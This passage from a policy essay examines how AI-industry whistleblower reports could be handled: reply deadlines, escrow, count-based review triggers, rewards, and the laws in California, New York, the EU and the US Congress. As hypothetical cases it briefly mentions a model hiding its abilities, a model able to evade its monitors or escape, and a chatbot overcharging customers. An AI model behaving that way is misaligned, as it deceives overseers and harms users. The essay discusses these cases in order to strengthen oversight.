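A deadline is a simple protection against response fatigue because it applies to the fifth report as much as to the first. The EU directive requires a firm or authority to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally to give feedback within three months, or six for an authority in justified cases. It also protects workers who go public after reporting to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, so workers can use the deadline to judge when it is reasonable to try somebody else.

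Staff can meet a reply deadline with a form letter. They may also close difficult cases early, as an SEC supervisor did with Madoff. A better rule would require staff to state in the reply what was checked and who is responsible for the next step.

Careful replies require enough staff. Beri and Baker cite critics who estimate that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people sifting tips. If 40 people handled the roughly 27,000 tips from fiscal year 2025, each would have about 675 a year, or about three every working day. Nobody can investigate an allegation about an AI model in a third of a day. An office that promises careful replies without hiring enough staff will probably send form letters instead.

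Three months is also too long for some AI risks, because a company can test and release a model in less time. An office needs a faster route for reports of imminent danger, with somebody on duty who can judge the technical claims.

### Escrow until a second person reports

In an escrow system, a worker writes a report and a third party keeps it sealed until somebody else reports the same problem, then releases both reports. Callisto, a US nonprofit, uses this kind of matching system for survivors of sexual assault who name the same perpetrator. Because nobody has to come forward alone, the system should encourage people who fear retaliation to report.

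Whether escrow produces more reports depends on how much more willing it makes people to file. Suppose three people know about a problem, and without escrow each has an independent 30 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent. With escrow, at least two must file, and if each is still 30 per cent likely to do so, the chance of a report falls to 22 per cent. Escrow would have to roughly double each person's chance of filing, to about 61 per cent, to get back to 66 per cent.

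Escrow works better for reports of harassment than for reports of dangerous AI. A serial harasser often has several victims, who can all name the same person. But only two or three researchers may have seen a particular AI test, and they may describe it so differently that nobody notices their reports match. For example, one might write that a model hid its abilities, and another that its scores were suspiciously low.

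A sealed report also can't serve as evidence that managers knew about a danger, since no manager has received it, and laws that protect reports to managers or regulators may not cover it. The danger remains while the report is sealed. An escrow for AI workers should at least let authors release their reports on their own at any time and should refuse to hold reports of imminent harm. It could still be useful for slower problems, such as a manager who repeatedly pressures staff to soften safety findings.

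### Mandatory review after a set number of reports

A count-based trigger requires an office to open a review once, say, three independent people have reported the same problem. This would make it harder for officials to dismiss complaints one at a time. But if officials wait for a third report before acting, a minor problem with three reports can be reviewed before a serious one with only one.

| Problem | Reports | Chance that it is real | Harm if it is | Expected harm |
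|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model can evade its monitors | 1 | 20% | $1 billion | $200 million |
| A chatbot overcharges some customers | 3 | 90% | $2 million | $1.8 million |

If the office reviews an issue only after three reports, it will review the overcharging but not the model, although the expected harm from the model is more than 100 times as large. If reports about the model arrive once every four months on average, the third will come about eight months after the first. If only two people saw the test, there will never be a third. A firm that knows the rule could also make a third report less likely by moving people to other teams.

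Flooding is the opposite failure. Suppose an office can complete 10 reviews a month, but organised campaigns push 20 complaints a month past the trigger. After six months, 60 reviews are waiting, and a serious new case will have to wait another six months. Even honest staff could cause this backlog by filing dozens of reports about a lawful business decision they object to.

Counting people instead of messages would stop one person from setting off the trigger with three emails. But it would not make the reports independent, because three colleagues may all be repeating the same rumour. The office would still need to ask what each person saw and how they know. Anonymity makes counting people harder, because one worker could pose as three. A lawyer or an outside body could confirm that the reporters are different employees without telling the office who they are.

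A count of reports is safer as a backstop. Staff would judge each report on its seriousness and evidence when it arrived, and could act on a single report. If they dismissed three independent reports about the same problem, a senior person who had not handled them would have to review those decisions. At Wells Fargo, such a rule would have required a review long before the OCC's examiners counted 700 complaints.

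### Published totals

Published totals let outsiders see whether people use a channel and whether anything happens afterwards. But a single total is easy to misread, as the SEC's tip figures and Stubben and Welch's results show.

Publishing totals for individual firms can also discourage reporting. If newspapers rank AI companies by complaints, managers will want fewer complaints, and discouraging staff from complaining is quicker than fixing problems. At a small company, a total of one might identify the person who reported. An office could instead publish industry-wide figures on how many different people reported, how long they waited for a substantive reply, and how many reports led to an investigation or a change. It should also separate first reports about a problem from later ones, which no regulator discussed here appears to do.

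### Rewards

Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, survey the economic research and report that rewards give people stronger incentives to expose misconduct but can have unwanted side effects. Beri and Baker favour rewards. Money appeared to motivate 27 per cent of the whistleblowers in their sample, although only four used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker suggest that an AI programme may need to pay more than the 10 to 30 per cent of penalties that the SEC offers, because AI workers can lose unusually lucrative careers.

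A company would have to pay a penalty of about $6.7 million for a 30 per cent award to replace the nearly $2 million in shares that Daniel Kokotajlo risked. If a worker saw a one-in-four chance of receiving the award, the penalty would have to be about $27 million for the expected award to match that sum. California's AI safety law, SB 53, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so even if the state paid awards, a 30 per cent award for one violation would be at most $300,000.

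Beri and Baker point out that the reward also has to be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise an insider and a firm could arrange a violation and share the profit. Although someone still has to read false tips, Beri and Baker worry less about them, arguing that such tips do little harm to compliance as long as they rarely succeed.

Repeated disclosures also raise the problem of whom to pay. If only the first reporter can get an award, people have a reason to hurry, but a second witness has no financial reason to corroborate. Qui tam law has a similar problem, because it bars a second suit over the same facts. If everyone who reports gets an equal share, people have a reason to recruit their friends. Paying people according to what their information adds avoids both problems, but officials may find that difficult to judge. None of these schemes helps a worker who reports a danger that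 is legal, because there is no penalty from which to pay an award.

### What companies have set up

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was the only major AI company with a published whistleblowing policy and that Anthropic was about to publish one. OpenAI had released its policy in October 2024, after a row over restrictive nondisclosure agreements. The policy gave few specific guarantees, and reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

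Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. OpenAI had not committed to this, and Alphabet and Meta did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing a policy. One AI company, which Koch would not name, sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

A published policy also doesn't guarantee that anyone answers the hotline. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes describes "paper" compliance programmes, in which firms have hotlines that don't work in practice, and notes how little anyone knew about whether hotlines were effective. Without figures on outcomes, AI workers can't easily tell whether their employer's hotline works.

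### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to have an internal reporting channel. Employees must be able to report anonymously, and the company must update them monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken. Its officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least quarterly, except when a report accuses one of them.

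The quarterly meeting is the closest the law comes to linking reports. Directors who see all the reports could notice a pattern, but the law does not require anybody to look for one or act on it. Three months is also a long wait if two reports in the same week describe the same escape.

The law's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a danger while doing other work might not qualify. The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The narrower eligibility would make any count-based trigger or escrow much less useful in California,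 because there might be no second protected person who knows about the problem.

Other employees can still rely on the state's general law when they report violations. SB 53 widens what they can report, because a large developer violates the act if it breaks its own published safety framework. A broken promise about testing can therefore be a reportable violation even if the testing was otherwise lawful. Luskin (2025), who criticises the protections overall, credits the law with recognising the need for a secure channel and requiring companies to tell workers their rights.

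The new protections cover reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Outside evaluators like METR, whose dealings with OpenAI featured in the October dismissals, are not on that list. From 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature an annual anonymised, aggregated summary of employees' reports. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests, so the summary may be outsiders' only way to judge how the office handles them. The law does not require the summary to separate first reports from repeated ones.

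From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will instead give large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The deadline applies to companies and does not require officials to respond to workers. But Sayidali and colleagues note that New York's whistleblower law, unlike most states', can protect workers who warn of dangers even when no law has been broken.

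### The European Union

The EU directive is stronger on replies to reports than on dangers that break no law, because it protects people who report breaches of EU law. The EU's AI Act creates legal duties for developers, which gives AI workers more breaches to report. In November 2025 the EU launched a secure online tool for sending reports about AI companies to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most capable models. A single office is well placed to link reports from different countries, though its staff would still have to make those links.

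### Federal proposals

| Rule or proposal | Whom it protects | Reply to the worker | Repeated reports | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Monthly updates from the largest developers | Directors see all internal reports quarterly | None |
| EU directive | Workers who report breaches of EU law | Within seven days, then normally three months | National law may allow closure if nothing is new | None required |
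| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former AI workers | No general deadline | No special rule | None |

Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would mainly protect people from retaliation rather than set up a new reporting channel. It would cover reports of violations of law and, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. MeriTalk reports that a worker who suffered retaliation could get twice the back pay owed, with interest. The bill offers no award for the information itself, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but the SEC's programme could still pay an AI worker who exposed a securities violation.

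Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored a matching House bill, and more than 20 public interest groups urged Congress to pass the legislation in June 2025, according to Fisher Phillips. Congress had not passed it by August 2026. Sayidali and colleagues thought the version that Grassley and Coons had proposed for the annual defence bill had the best chance of a vote. That version would also protect contractors, who may be the only outsiders to see some tests. Two broader proposals, the draft Great American AI Act and a bill from Representative Lieu's office, also include whistleblower protections.

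Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* argues that Grassley's bill should also cover reports that a company ignored its own safety procedures. This would especially help with repeated disclosures, because two workers who may disagree about how dangerous a model is can both say whether the company skipped a required test, and an investigator can check what they report.

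None of these whistleblower proposals focuses on connecting reports, though a narrower plan in the House draft of the defence bill comes closer. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a programme for the Defense Department to track and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with provisions for protected disclosures. Staff could compare a worker's warning with earlier incidents, but only within that department.

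Insiders' warnings have also contributed to demands for other kinds of law. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, a coalition told senators that the summer's AI incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" warranted a strong response. It called for, at minimum, binding safety standards, independent evaluations and respect for state laws, and listed whistleblower protections among other measures that deserved attention. Those priorities make sense if the main obstacle is officials' lack of legal power, since even a perfectly designed channel can deliver a warning to an official without the power to act on it.

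*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress on 4 December, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also require models to meet government safety standards and put government evaluators inside AI companies. A worker could then report that a model failed a required standard, rather than report a risk that broke no law, possibly to an on-site evaluator who had already heard a similar concern from another team. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.
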